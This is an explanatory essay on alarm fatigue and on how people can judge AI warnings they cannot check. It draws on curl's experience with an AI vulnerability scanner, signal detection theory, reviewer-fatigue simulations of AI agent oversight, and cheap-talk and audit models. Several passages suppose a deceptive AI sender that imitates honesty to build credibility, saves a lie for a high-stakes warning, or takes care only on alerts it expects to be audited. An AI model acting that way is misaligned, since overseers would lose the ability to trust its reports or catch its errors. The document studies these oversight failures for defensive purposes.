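# Alarm fatigue and the credibility of AI warnings that humans cannot verify

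## What alarm fatigue is, and what it means that a warning cannot be checked

Alarm fatigue is the weakening of people's response to alerts after they have received many that were false or needed no action. Researchers have studied it mostly in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound so often that nurses stop reacting to them. It can arise wherever a machine monitors for problems and a person has to respond. AI systems now do this kind of monitoring and report flaws in software, gaps in proofs and weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Some of these warnings are unverifiable, meaning that the receiver cannot find out whether they are true before having to decide what to do. The receiver must then judge them mainly by the sender's past record, which false alarms damage.

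On 5 November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities in their code. It came from OSS Scanner, a service run by the AI company Anthropic that searches important open-source software for security flaws. Curl had asked to join. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describes what happened in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). He filed the reports over several days so that they would not all reach the team at once, and the team worked hard for days to reach a first verdict on each. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a fix that would have created the weakness it warned about.

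Curl's maintainers know their code well and had volunteered for this, but other maintainers are in a harder position. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once. Each report may take a maintainer two to eight hours of unplanned work. Many senders cannot answer follow-up questions, which suggests that an AI found the flaw and the sender is only passing it on. The maintainer then has a plausible report but no time to test it and no one to ask about it.

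### The vocabulary of alarms

A detector can raise an alert when the problem it looks for is present (a hit) or absent (a false alarm). It can also stay silent when the problem is present (a miss) or absent (a correct silence). The receiver gets every hit and false alarm, but misses are discovered late or never, so nobody knows how many flaws in curl the scanner overlooked.

Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are true. In the curl batch, it depends on what counts as a true alert. Five of the 45 alerts (11%) identified a vulnerability, while 41 (91%) identified some defect worth fixing. Curl had been raising its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% figure might have been higher for the same reports a year earlier. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects, describes a simpler case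 in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). If a program already requires full administrator rights to run, a report that it can take privileged actions is correct but doesn't describe a vulnerability, and a maintainer may still need hours or days to work that out.

The base rate is how often the problem occurs among all the cases examined. When the problem is very rare, even an accurate detector can send mostly false alarms. The threshold is how strong the signs of a problem must be before the detector raises an alert. Lowering it turns some misses into hits and some correct silences into false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Unless the detector can perfectly separate cases with the problem from cases without it, whoever sets the threshold is deciding whether misses or false alarms are worse.

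### Three conditions under one name

Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition, and many of the publications didn't define the term at all. They also counted 27 ways of measuring the condition, 16 of them questionnaires or rating scales. Part of the problem is that the term covers at least three things, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

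One cause of alarm fatigue is lost trust, or the cry-wolf effect. Frequent false alarms reduce people's confidence in the alarm until they disregard it, even in a real emergency. Someone who has found nine alerts in ten to be false has good reason to doubt the next one, so disregarding it need not be a failure of attention. They will stop doubting only if the alerts improve and they can see the improvement.

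Unlike distrust, overload does not require false alarms. Michels and colleagues note that too many true alarms can also cause alarm fatigue. In the interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one intensive-care nurse likened the effect to building up a tolerance. Another said that when a patient has been on the ward for several days and the same alarm keeps sounding, the nurse presses the silence button without checking. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* calls the most dangerous form "conditioned inattention", in which clinicians assume, without thinking about it, that an alarm is unlikely to be life-threatening. That assumption comes from experience with earlier alarms, so overload and distrust overlap in practice, and researchers who record only slow responses cannot tell the two apart.

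Other alerts, which intensive-care staff call non-actionable, are true but need no action. For example, a patient's oxygen level or heart rate may go out of range and return to normal within seconds. A ward can be noisy even when most of its alarms are true. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false.

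Curl had this kind of trouble in late 2026, when its key maintainers were also close to the limit of what they could handle. Stenberg refuses to call the AI reports "slop" because they are typically accurate, and he says that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring. But each report ran to hundreds of lines, and 80% of the scanner's findings were real bugs wrongly labeled as vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg adds that human reporters are also poor at telling the two apart. The team needed a sender that could tell which findings mattered and hold back the rest, and more accurate bug-finding would not have helped much.

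### How a receiver can check a warning

Some warnings come with a test that anyone can run. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos had found on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack is easy to verify, because the code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that exists as a public challenge. A doubter can run it and see whether it recovers the secret keys. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now requires reports about its own systems to include a working proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can actually exploit the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. The rule moves much of the work of checking from the receiver to the sender. But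 a quick test that shows a flaw is real reveals much less about whether it matters. Many of the curl findings arrived with code that reproduced the problem, and most of them still turned out to be minor bugs.

Other claims take experts a long time to check. Anthropic's second result that month was an attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher used almost everywhere. This version has seven rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher has at least ten. Anthropic said the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous ones, but nobody can test that by running it, because it takes about 2<sup>89</sup> cipher operations, far beyond any computer. Green says the attack exists only as an analysis on paper, which may or may not hold up once someone works out all the details. He thinks verification has become the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look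 real than at producing real ones.

Even specialists may rely on AI for such work. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic showed several cryptographers a new attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind some of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Two weeks later they published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They judged that the attack would need vastly more computation against the current US standards than older attacks, which are themselves infeasible. They used AI models to estimate how much computation it would need.

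A machine-checked proof removes most of this labour. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they take it to mean, as Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*. That statement can be badly wrong. For *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate a textbook into Lean and then compared the statements with the book. Where the book has a theorem about matrices of any size, the agent had proved seven separate theorems, for sizes one to seven. Elsewhere it had added assumptions that the book does not make, or covered only part of a definition. Lean correctly accepted all of it, because the proofs were valid, but they did not prove what the book states.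 Famous theorems avoid this problem because their statements can be compared with a reference copy. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a program confirmed that the proved statement matched the one already in Lean's public library. A warning about a newly found danger has no such reference copy, so people must read the statement themselves.

There may be no way to test or prove a forecast in advance. People who receive a hurricane warning have to decide whether to leave before they find out whether it was correct.

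Finally, some warnings give the receiver no way to check them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, because attackers could use them. They still urged everyone to speed up the move to newer encryption, and said that they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The US government had received the findings and could examine them, but a bank or a hospital had to take the warning on trust, so whether a warning can be checked depends on who receives it.

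Evidence can also be available but useless because no human can follow it. This is not yet common, but it may become so. Green reports that an expert doing advanced research can easily find the point at which a model goes from helpful to clueless, but that this point keeps moving further out.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

Waiting to see what happens can test a warning only if the response doesn't change the outcome. Evacuating a coast does not turn a storm, so people can still check whether the forecaster was right. But suppose a company replaces its encryption after a warning of attack, and no attack succeeds. The warning may have saved the company, or there may never have been any danger. The company can't tell which, because acting on the warning removed the evidence that would have shown whether it was right.

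When people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm to anyone counting disasters, so a good warner can lose credibility by being obeyed. A bad warner can also claim, after any uneventful year, that its warnings prevented a disaster.

In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, Brenda Mackie argues that a sound warning is no more refuted when the danger fails to appear than fire insurance is wasted when the house does not burn. The comparison is fair for any warning that states a probability, since a one-in-five chance of disaster is compatible with no disaster. But the same argument can be used to defend any single careless warning, and carelessness can only be detected over a long series. Of all the dangers that a sender puts at one in five, about a fifth should occur. This match between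 stated confidence and actual frequency is called calibration, and it too becomes hard to measure once people act on the warnings and change what happens. Mackie advises explaining afterwards why the danger did not appear. People who understand the reason for a single false alarm are usually no less responsive to the next warning, though she separates this from the effect of repeated false alarms.

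A warning about something that already exists is easier to check than a warning about a future event. Curl's old code still contains its flaws after the maintainers have fixed the new version, so anyone can test it. The same may be true of the cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI describe them as lying in the underlying mathematics, so if somebody publishes the details, experts could still check the claim years after everyone has changed systems.

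### Ignoring a true warning, obeying a false one

Someone who cannot check a warning may ignore a real problem or act on a false one, and OSS Scanner's reports to curl could have led to either mistake. Some time before the batch of 45, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which could under rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A team that routinely discarded the scanner's reports would have left that flaw unfixed. But if the team had routinely trusted the scanner, it would have introduced the vulnerability itself by acting on the finding that had the matter backwards. False alarms can also hurt people directly. Mackie notes that some people had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress after the mistaken emergency alert across Hawaii on 13 January 2018.

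Human oversight is supposed to guard against both errors, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed, and that whether they catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are. An overseer who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so creates an illusion of control. When a warning cannot be verified, the overseer lacks the understanding needed to tell whether to act on it.

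An AI that warns people about things they cannot check must decide how confident to be before it raises an alert and how to state that confidence. It must also decide what justification to offer someone who cannot follow the whole argument, and how often it can send alerts before people stop reading them. Its overseers need a way to know whom to believe, even though they rarely see the misses and often cannot learn what would have happened had they ignored a warning.

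## Theory: when to raise an alert if problems are rare and attention is limited

An AI monitor usually can't be certain that there is a problem, so it needs a rule for how likely a problem must be to justify interrupting someone. The standard rule weighs the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a miss, and assumes that people read the hundredth alert as carefully as the first. Much of the recent theory is about what to do when people read later alerts less carefully.

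### Overlapping scores

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertain evidence. Each case has a score for how suspicious it looks, and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alert. Real problems tend to score higher than harmless cases, but the two groups overlap. In the textbook version, the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The detection rate is the share of real problems above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases above it.

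A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 40% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 1.1. One with rates of 99% and 1% has a d′ of about 4.7. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together without changing d′, so two detectors that send very different numbers of alerts can be equally sensitive.

The textbook version also assumes that each case either is a problem or isn't. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) combined the theory with fuzzy logic, which lets an event belong to a category to some degree. That would suit the curl reports, most of which described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The yes-or-no version is enough to show how rarity affects when to raise an alert.

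### Rare problems and precision

Call the base rate b, the detection rate h and the false alarm rate f. A case picked at random has a probability b × h of being a real problem that triggers an alert, and a probability (1 − b) × f of being a harmless case that triggers one. Bayes' rule then gives the precision:

precision = (b × h) / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of bad cases and 99% of harmless ones. If it examines 10,000 cases a day and ten are bad, it detects 9.9 of them on average. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 9,990 harmless cases. The receiver therefore gets about 10 true alerts and 100 false ones a day, a precision of 9%.

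Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false, even if the alarm is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. If the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower precision, the share of alarms that are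 real, only from 66% to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more. At 100 false alarms a day, precision would be about 2%. Axelsson had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting the alarms well before that point.

Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more logs while break-ins do not increase at the same rate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), cites a recent measurement at one large organisation, where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

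A detector that works very well where faults are common can therefore be useless where they are rare. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) kept a detector at 80% detection and 40% false alarms and changed only how often faults occurred. As the base rate rose from 5% to 80%, precision rose from about 10% to about 90%. Participants could not check individual alarms, so precision was the main information they had for judging them.

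When an AI warns of a new kind of danger, usually nobody knows the base rate. In the example above, if one case in 10,000 were bad instead of one in 1,000, the same monitor's precision would fall from 9% to 1%. So developers can measure detection and false alarm rates on test cases and still not know what share of the alerts will be true in use.

### The cost rule

Low precision does not by itself make an alert a mistake. Let p be the probability that a case is a real problem. An alert does harm only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Silence does harm only if the problem is real, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). An alert is the cheaper choice when

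p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. The table uses this ratio for the example monitor, assumes bell curves of equal width, and varies only the threshold.

| False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Misses a day | Precision | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 105 |
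| 0.15% (the 2% rule) | 9.5 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 39% | 38 |
| 0.1% | 9.4 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 49% | 40 |
| 0.01% | 8.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 89% | 89 |

The 2% rule gives the lowest loss. The weakest alerts it sends are 98% likely to be false, but 39% of all its alerts are true. The strictest setting looks best to the receiver because nine in ten of its alerts are true, but its loss is more than twice as high because of misses that the receiver doesn't see.

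The rule works only if p is calibrated. A monitor that reports 2% when the real frequency is 0.2% will send many alerts that the rule is meant to prevent. Someone also has to decide how bad a missed problem is compared with an unnecessary alert, and a bank and a hobbyist may reasonably decide differently.

### When one alert weakens the next

The cost rule treats every alert as a separate decision. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) shows how much can go wrong when false alarms make people less willing to act. In its opening example, based on the fable, the villagers lose $60 of work by running to the flock, and a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. Under the cost rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three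 false alarms.

Roulston and Smith therefore added a compliance rate q, the probability that people act on a warning. If the event has probability p, acting costs C and an unprotected loss costs L, the expected cost of a warning is qC + (1 − q)pL. As long as q is constant, the best threshold is still C/L, which is the ordinary cost rule in different notation. But suppose q rises with the threshold, because a stricter forecaster gives fewer false warnings. In their simplest version, q equals the threshold and forecasts of every probability are equally common. When C is much smaller than L, the ordinary rule puts the threshold close to zero, but total cost is lowest at a threshold of about 1/√3, or 58%.

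They then tried other compliance curves and made confident forecasts rarer. With a C/L of 1%, a threshold of about 30% gave the largest gain, cutting the expected cost by more than half. The gain fell below 5% when people were very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts were rare. An AI that looks for rare dangers on behalf of a wary audience would therefore recover little of the loss from distrust by raising its threshold. The size of these effects depends on the compliance curve, which Roulston and Smith assumed and described as poorly understood.

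Human factors researchers had reached a similar conclusion earlier. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an alarm and its operator as two detectors with partly overlapping evidence, and found that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the pair. According to the summary of their result in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), the pair may outperform the human alone only if the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

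Lost trust is one reason for this, but alerts also take time and attention, even when they are true. Let s be the harm that an alert does by reducing attention to later ones. The expected cost of an alert becomes (1 − p) × C(false alarm) + s, and the threshold becomes

[C(false alarm) + s] / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Suppose five more real problems will turn up today, and each alert lowers the receiver's chance of catching each one by one percentage point. With the harm from a miss still set at 50, s is 0.01 × 5 × 50 = 2.5, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 7%. The ordinary rule leaves out s, which results in too many alerts.

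A busy receiver may also raise their threshold for checking, even if they are neither tired nor distrustful. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that reviews AI drafts while other work waits. The reviewer checks a draft only if its probability of containing an error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors and K is the loss from an error that escapes. In one example, risky drafts become more common, each takes longer to deal with, and the queue grows. The reviewer's threshold then rises from 11% to 33%, although the team is busy only 62% of the time, up from 50%. The reviewer skips more drafts just as more of them contain errors, even though each decision is a sensible use of time.

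### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes fatigue in a simulation of oversight for AI agents, which are programs that run commands and edit files for a user. An AI guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human for approval, so an escalation is a kind of alert.

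Turan assembled 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Some were disguised deletion commands, and others looked alarming but were harmless. The penalty was 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked. With these penalties and a reviewer who never made mistakes, escalating almost everything gave the lowest overall penalty.

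Turan then gave the reviewer a reliability that depends on ℓ, the number of escalations so far:

r(ℓ) = max(r<sub>min</sub>, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity and r<sub>min</sub> is 0.2. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of escalations reaches C. Each further escalation lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th escalation and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. Turan varied the guard's threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

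| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating every action let more danger through than escalating 64% to 72% of them. But Turan simulated the reviewers and assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The result follows from that assumption, because if reliability falls fast enough with load, escalations beyond some point must do more harm than good. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real reviewers to measure the curve.

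The percentages also depend on an unusual mix of cases, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous and most escalations were therefore justified. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, escalating 64% of them would overwhelm the reviewer with harmless ones, and the best rate would probably be far lower. The labels are uncertain too, because they are one person's judgments. When Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance), agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

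### Experts with quotas, queues and fatigue

Turan drew on research into learning to defer, in which an AI decides which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human expert. Early versions treated the expert as always available and equally accurate all day.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added a limit on how many cases each expert can take. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case. It then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimize the expected harm from errors while keeping every expert within the limit. The limit applies to a period such as a day, because a workload that is manageable on average over a month can still be too heavy on some days.

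DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in a test with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. The test used applications for bank accounts, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. When the alert model's threshold was set to flag 5% of legitimate applications, about 11% of its alerts were real fraud. When it was set to flag 15%, the share fell to about 6%. The simulated analysts don't tire, so they judge the last case in a quota as well as the first.

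Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, modelled fatigue itself. In their system, FALCON, an expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one version it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Each case the AI passes to the expert adds one unit of workload. The AI considers both the difficulty of the case and the workload so far, so it may keep a hard case that it would have passed to a fresh expert. On image-classification tasks, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods when the AI handled the same share of cases. But these experts were also simulated. They recover only between sessions, and an easy case tires them as much as a hard one.

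The two systems imply different alert policies for an AI. Under a quota, another alert has no added downside until the quota runs out. With fatigue, every alert after the warm-up makes later ones less useful, so an AI should hold back well before the receiver reaches capacity. FALCON sets both a minimum and a maximum for the human's share of the work, and its warm-up phase implies that someone who receives very few alerts may handle them worse.

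Experts can also fall behind without tiring. In the model from *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), unanswered cases pile up whenever the AI passes cases to experts faster than they can answer them. A policy that accounts for the queue then does better than one based only on the AI's confidence. The queue makes no difference if the experts clear each case before the next arrives.

### Four ways to limit alerts

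A fixed alert budget is the simplest protection for the receiver. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) formulates it for monitors of AI agents as choosing the threshold that detects the most problems while keeping the false alarm rate under a cap. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much a miss matters, but misses still happen. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), a system that warns of rare episodes in traded securities caught 11.5% of episodes with a budget of half a false alert per security per year, 24.1% with a budget of one, and 42.5% with a budget of two. The actual numbers of false alerts were 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64, because a threshold chosen on past data does not hit its target exactly on new data.

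A budget that limits all alerts, rather than only false ones, has another weakness, because the same number can be generous in one setting and tiny in another. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a paper on how auditors find irregular bookkeeping entries, 100 entries made up 2.9% of one company's ledger and 0.04% of another's. A fixed number of alerts also leaves out real problems on days when there are many, and may encourage weak alerts on days when there are few.

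When a reviewer can check only a fixed number of alerts, the ranking determines which ones the reviewer checks. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) examines this problem for a language model's answers. Only the order of the answers matters, so the scores need not be calibrated. This helps an AI that is good at telling which of two findings is more suspicious but poor at stating how likely either is to be a real problem. But the order has to be right near the top. For one model and set of mathematics problems, two scoring methods showed no clear difference over the whole ranking, yet when the reviewer could check only 5% of answers, one method caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

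A ranking shows which findings are more serious than others, but not how serious any of them is. The top ten may all be serious or all be trivial, and the order alone gives the receiver no reason to read an eleventh. One kind of problem can also take up all the receiver's attention, so *Machine learning for journal entry testing* counts how far down the list an auditor must read before each type of irregularity appears. A high rank also doesn't justify the alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a bare risk score forces reviewers either to find the problem again themselves or to trust the classifier without a check they have time to do.

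Batching holds alerts back and delivers them together, so the AI can merge duplicates and compare findings before it interrupts anyone. Waiting can also bring more evidence. In the example with 10,000 cases a day, one alert is 9% likely to be true, but a second alert on the same case from an equally good and fully independent detector would raise that to 91%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes waiting-time policies for this setting as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all.

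Batching delays alerts, so it suits a flaw that has sat in old code for years better than an attack in progress. It also doesn't correct a poor ranking. In *CT0* (2026), a test of AI models for cybersecurity, software grouped alerts, ranked each hour's groups at the end of the hour and passed on the top quarter. One model's selection contained only 6% of the groups with a confirmed attack label, while a random quarter would have contained about 25%. The selection did include alerts from half of the attack stages, which may matter more to a defender than the number of alerts, but most of the selected groups were still the wrong ones.

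With a rising threshold, the AI needs stronger evidence to raise an alert as the receiver's queue grows or attention runs down. This approach follows most directly from the models of fatigue and congestion, and Roulston and Smith note that the best threshold will change over time if people's compliance depends on recent false alarms. But the AI would report a finding on a quiet morning and withhold the same finding on a busy afternoon, so the receiver could no longer tell what silence means. Bartolucci and Vivo also point out that work is often riskiest when it is busiest, and a rising threshold would then hide the most problems when there are the most to find.

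An AI can limit this damage by keeping its stated probability separate from its decision to interrupt. Roulston and Smith argue that forecasters who give probabilities should never adjust them to make up for how people respond. By the same reasoning, an AI facing a full queue may be justified in logging a 5% risk instead of sending an alert, but it should still record the risk as 5%. The receiver can then review it when they have time, and the AI's calibration can still be measured.

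Whichever limit the AI uses, someone has to find out what it holds back. Gulati and Wunder give a formula for the share of bad cases among those that nobody reviewed:

remaining risk = base rate × (1 − share of problems caught) / (1 − share of cases reviewed)

If the receiver in the example reviews the 100 most suspicious of the day's 10,000 cases and catches nine of the ten problems, the remaining risk is 0.1% × 0.1 / 0.99, or about one in 9,900. But the formula depends on how many problems the AI missed, which the receiver can learn only by auditing cases that the AI did not flag. A random audit of 1,000 of these cases would include the one remaining problem only about one day in ten. So when problems are rare, even a large audit will usually find nothing, whether the AI misses one or two problems a day.

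## Theory: why believe a warning that you cannot check

A sender can follow the cost rule perfectly and still persuade nobody, because the receiver can't see which rule the sender is following. Someone who gets a warning they can't check has to consider why the sender sent it. The danger may be real, the sender may have made an honest mistake, or the sender may gain by causing alarm. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1980s. More recently, computer scientists have looked for ways for a weak checker to test the claims of a much more capable AI.

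### Cheap talk and reputation

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send and the receiver cannot verify it. How much it can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If the two sides have common interests, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own) where the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the sender might as well send meaningless messages.

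Most senders fall somewhere in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose a danger can have any level from 0 to 100, all equally likely. The receiver wants a response that matches the danger, and the sender always wants one that is 10 points stronger. The receiver can't trust an exact figure, because the sender would inflate it. But the sender can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 30. The receiver then responds with the middle of the range, either 15 or 65. At a danger of exactly 30, the sender wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 it prefers 15 and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie. No finer scale is credible, and if the sender wants a response 25 or more points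 too strong, no message is credible. A receiver who suspects an AI of mild alarmism should therefore read "87% likely" as meaning only "high".

Doubts about the sender can greatly weaken a warning. Suppose a danger has a 2% probability before anyone warns of it. An honest source detects 90% of real dangers and gives false alarms in 5% of harmless cases. If the receiver is certain that the source is honest, a warning raises the probability of danger to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the source is biased and warns whatever it sees. The receiver would then get a warning in 92% of dangerous cases and 24% of harmless ones, so a warning would raise the probability to only about 7%.

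| What the receiver believes about the source | Danger after a warning | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20% chance that it always warns | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% chance that it always warns | 4% | 0.2% |
| 20% chance that it never warns | 27% | 0.6% |

The warning also damages the source's reputation. It raises the probability that the source is biased from 20% to 79%, because an honest source would have warned in only 7% of cases. The last row shows that a source suspected of the opposite bias, hiding dangers, is fully credible when it warns, but its silence is less reassuring.

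In this example a single silence would prove the source honest, since the biased type never stays silent. A cleverer biased source would imitate an honest one for a while. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled how someone with uncertain motives becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. Suppose credibility is worth 1 unit a month to a source, and each month there is a 90% chance that the relationship continues. Staying honest is then worth 10 units, so the source gains by lying only if one lie brings in more than that. A good record on small matters is therefore weak evidence about a warning with very high stakes. An AI's developer may also replace the model that earned the record with one that behaves differently.

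### Random audits

An audit gives the receiver evidence that does not depend on the sender's motives. The receiver picks some alerts at random and investigates each one until the truth is clear. If 5% of alerts were false, the chance that 59 randomly chosen alerts would all be true is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%. So if all 59 turn out to be true, the receiver can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of alerts are false. Showing that fewer than 1% are false takes 299 checks. If one of the checked alerts turns out to be false, the receiver needs 93 checks instead of 59 to support the 5% claim. At two to eight hours per report, the range Robinson gave for open-source maintainers, 59 checks would take one person 3 to 12 working weeks and 299 would take 15 to 60.

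An honest AI that warns of rare dangers would usually fail this test, because most of its alerts may be false even when it is right to send them. The auditor can test its calibration instead. If the AI rates each of 100 alerts as 20% likely to be true, and fewer than 12 or more than 28 turn out to be true, that would be good evidence that its probabilities are wrong.

The sample has to be random because some alerts are easier to check than others. Suppose half of an AI's alerts are easy to check, and all of these are true. The other half are hard to check, and half of them are false. An auditor who picks only the easy ones will never find an error, although a quarter of all alerts are false. An AI that can predict which alerts the auditor will pick could also be careful with only those, so the auditor should draw the sample after the AI has sent its alerts.

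Audits also require that someone can find out, with enough effort, whether an alert was true, so they can cover suspected software flaws but not attacks that precautions may have prevented. The alerts that an auditor can check are good evidence about the others only if the AI produces both in the same way. Even a large audit may miss a rare lie. A sender that lies in one alert out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing 299 random checks, and passing them gives little assurance if the sender saves its lie for an important occasion.

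### Costly signals and penalties

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of models from cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Between them are models in which the sender can lie but faces a penalty for it. Suppose a biased sender gains B from a false warning, has a probability a of being exposed, and receives a penalty F if exposed. The sender expects to lose by lying if a × F is greater than B. An alert budget works similarly, because a sender who uses an alert on a weak finding has one fewer for a strong one. But the budget does little to stop a sender who wants to raise only one big false alarm.

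A sender can also show its intentions by voluntarily accepting a loss. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is developing powerful AI and wants to convince a rival that it would not use the AI to violate the rival's sovereignty. Only the state developing the AI knows whether it would. Accepting a loss is informative in such a game if a state with worse intentions would lose too much by doing the same.

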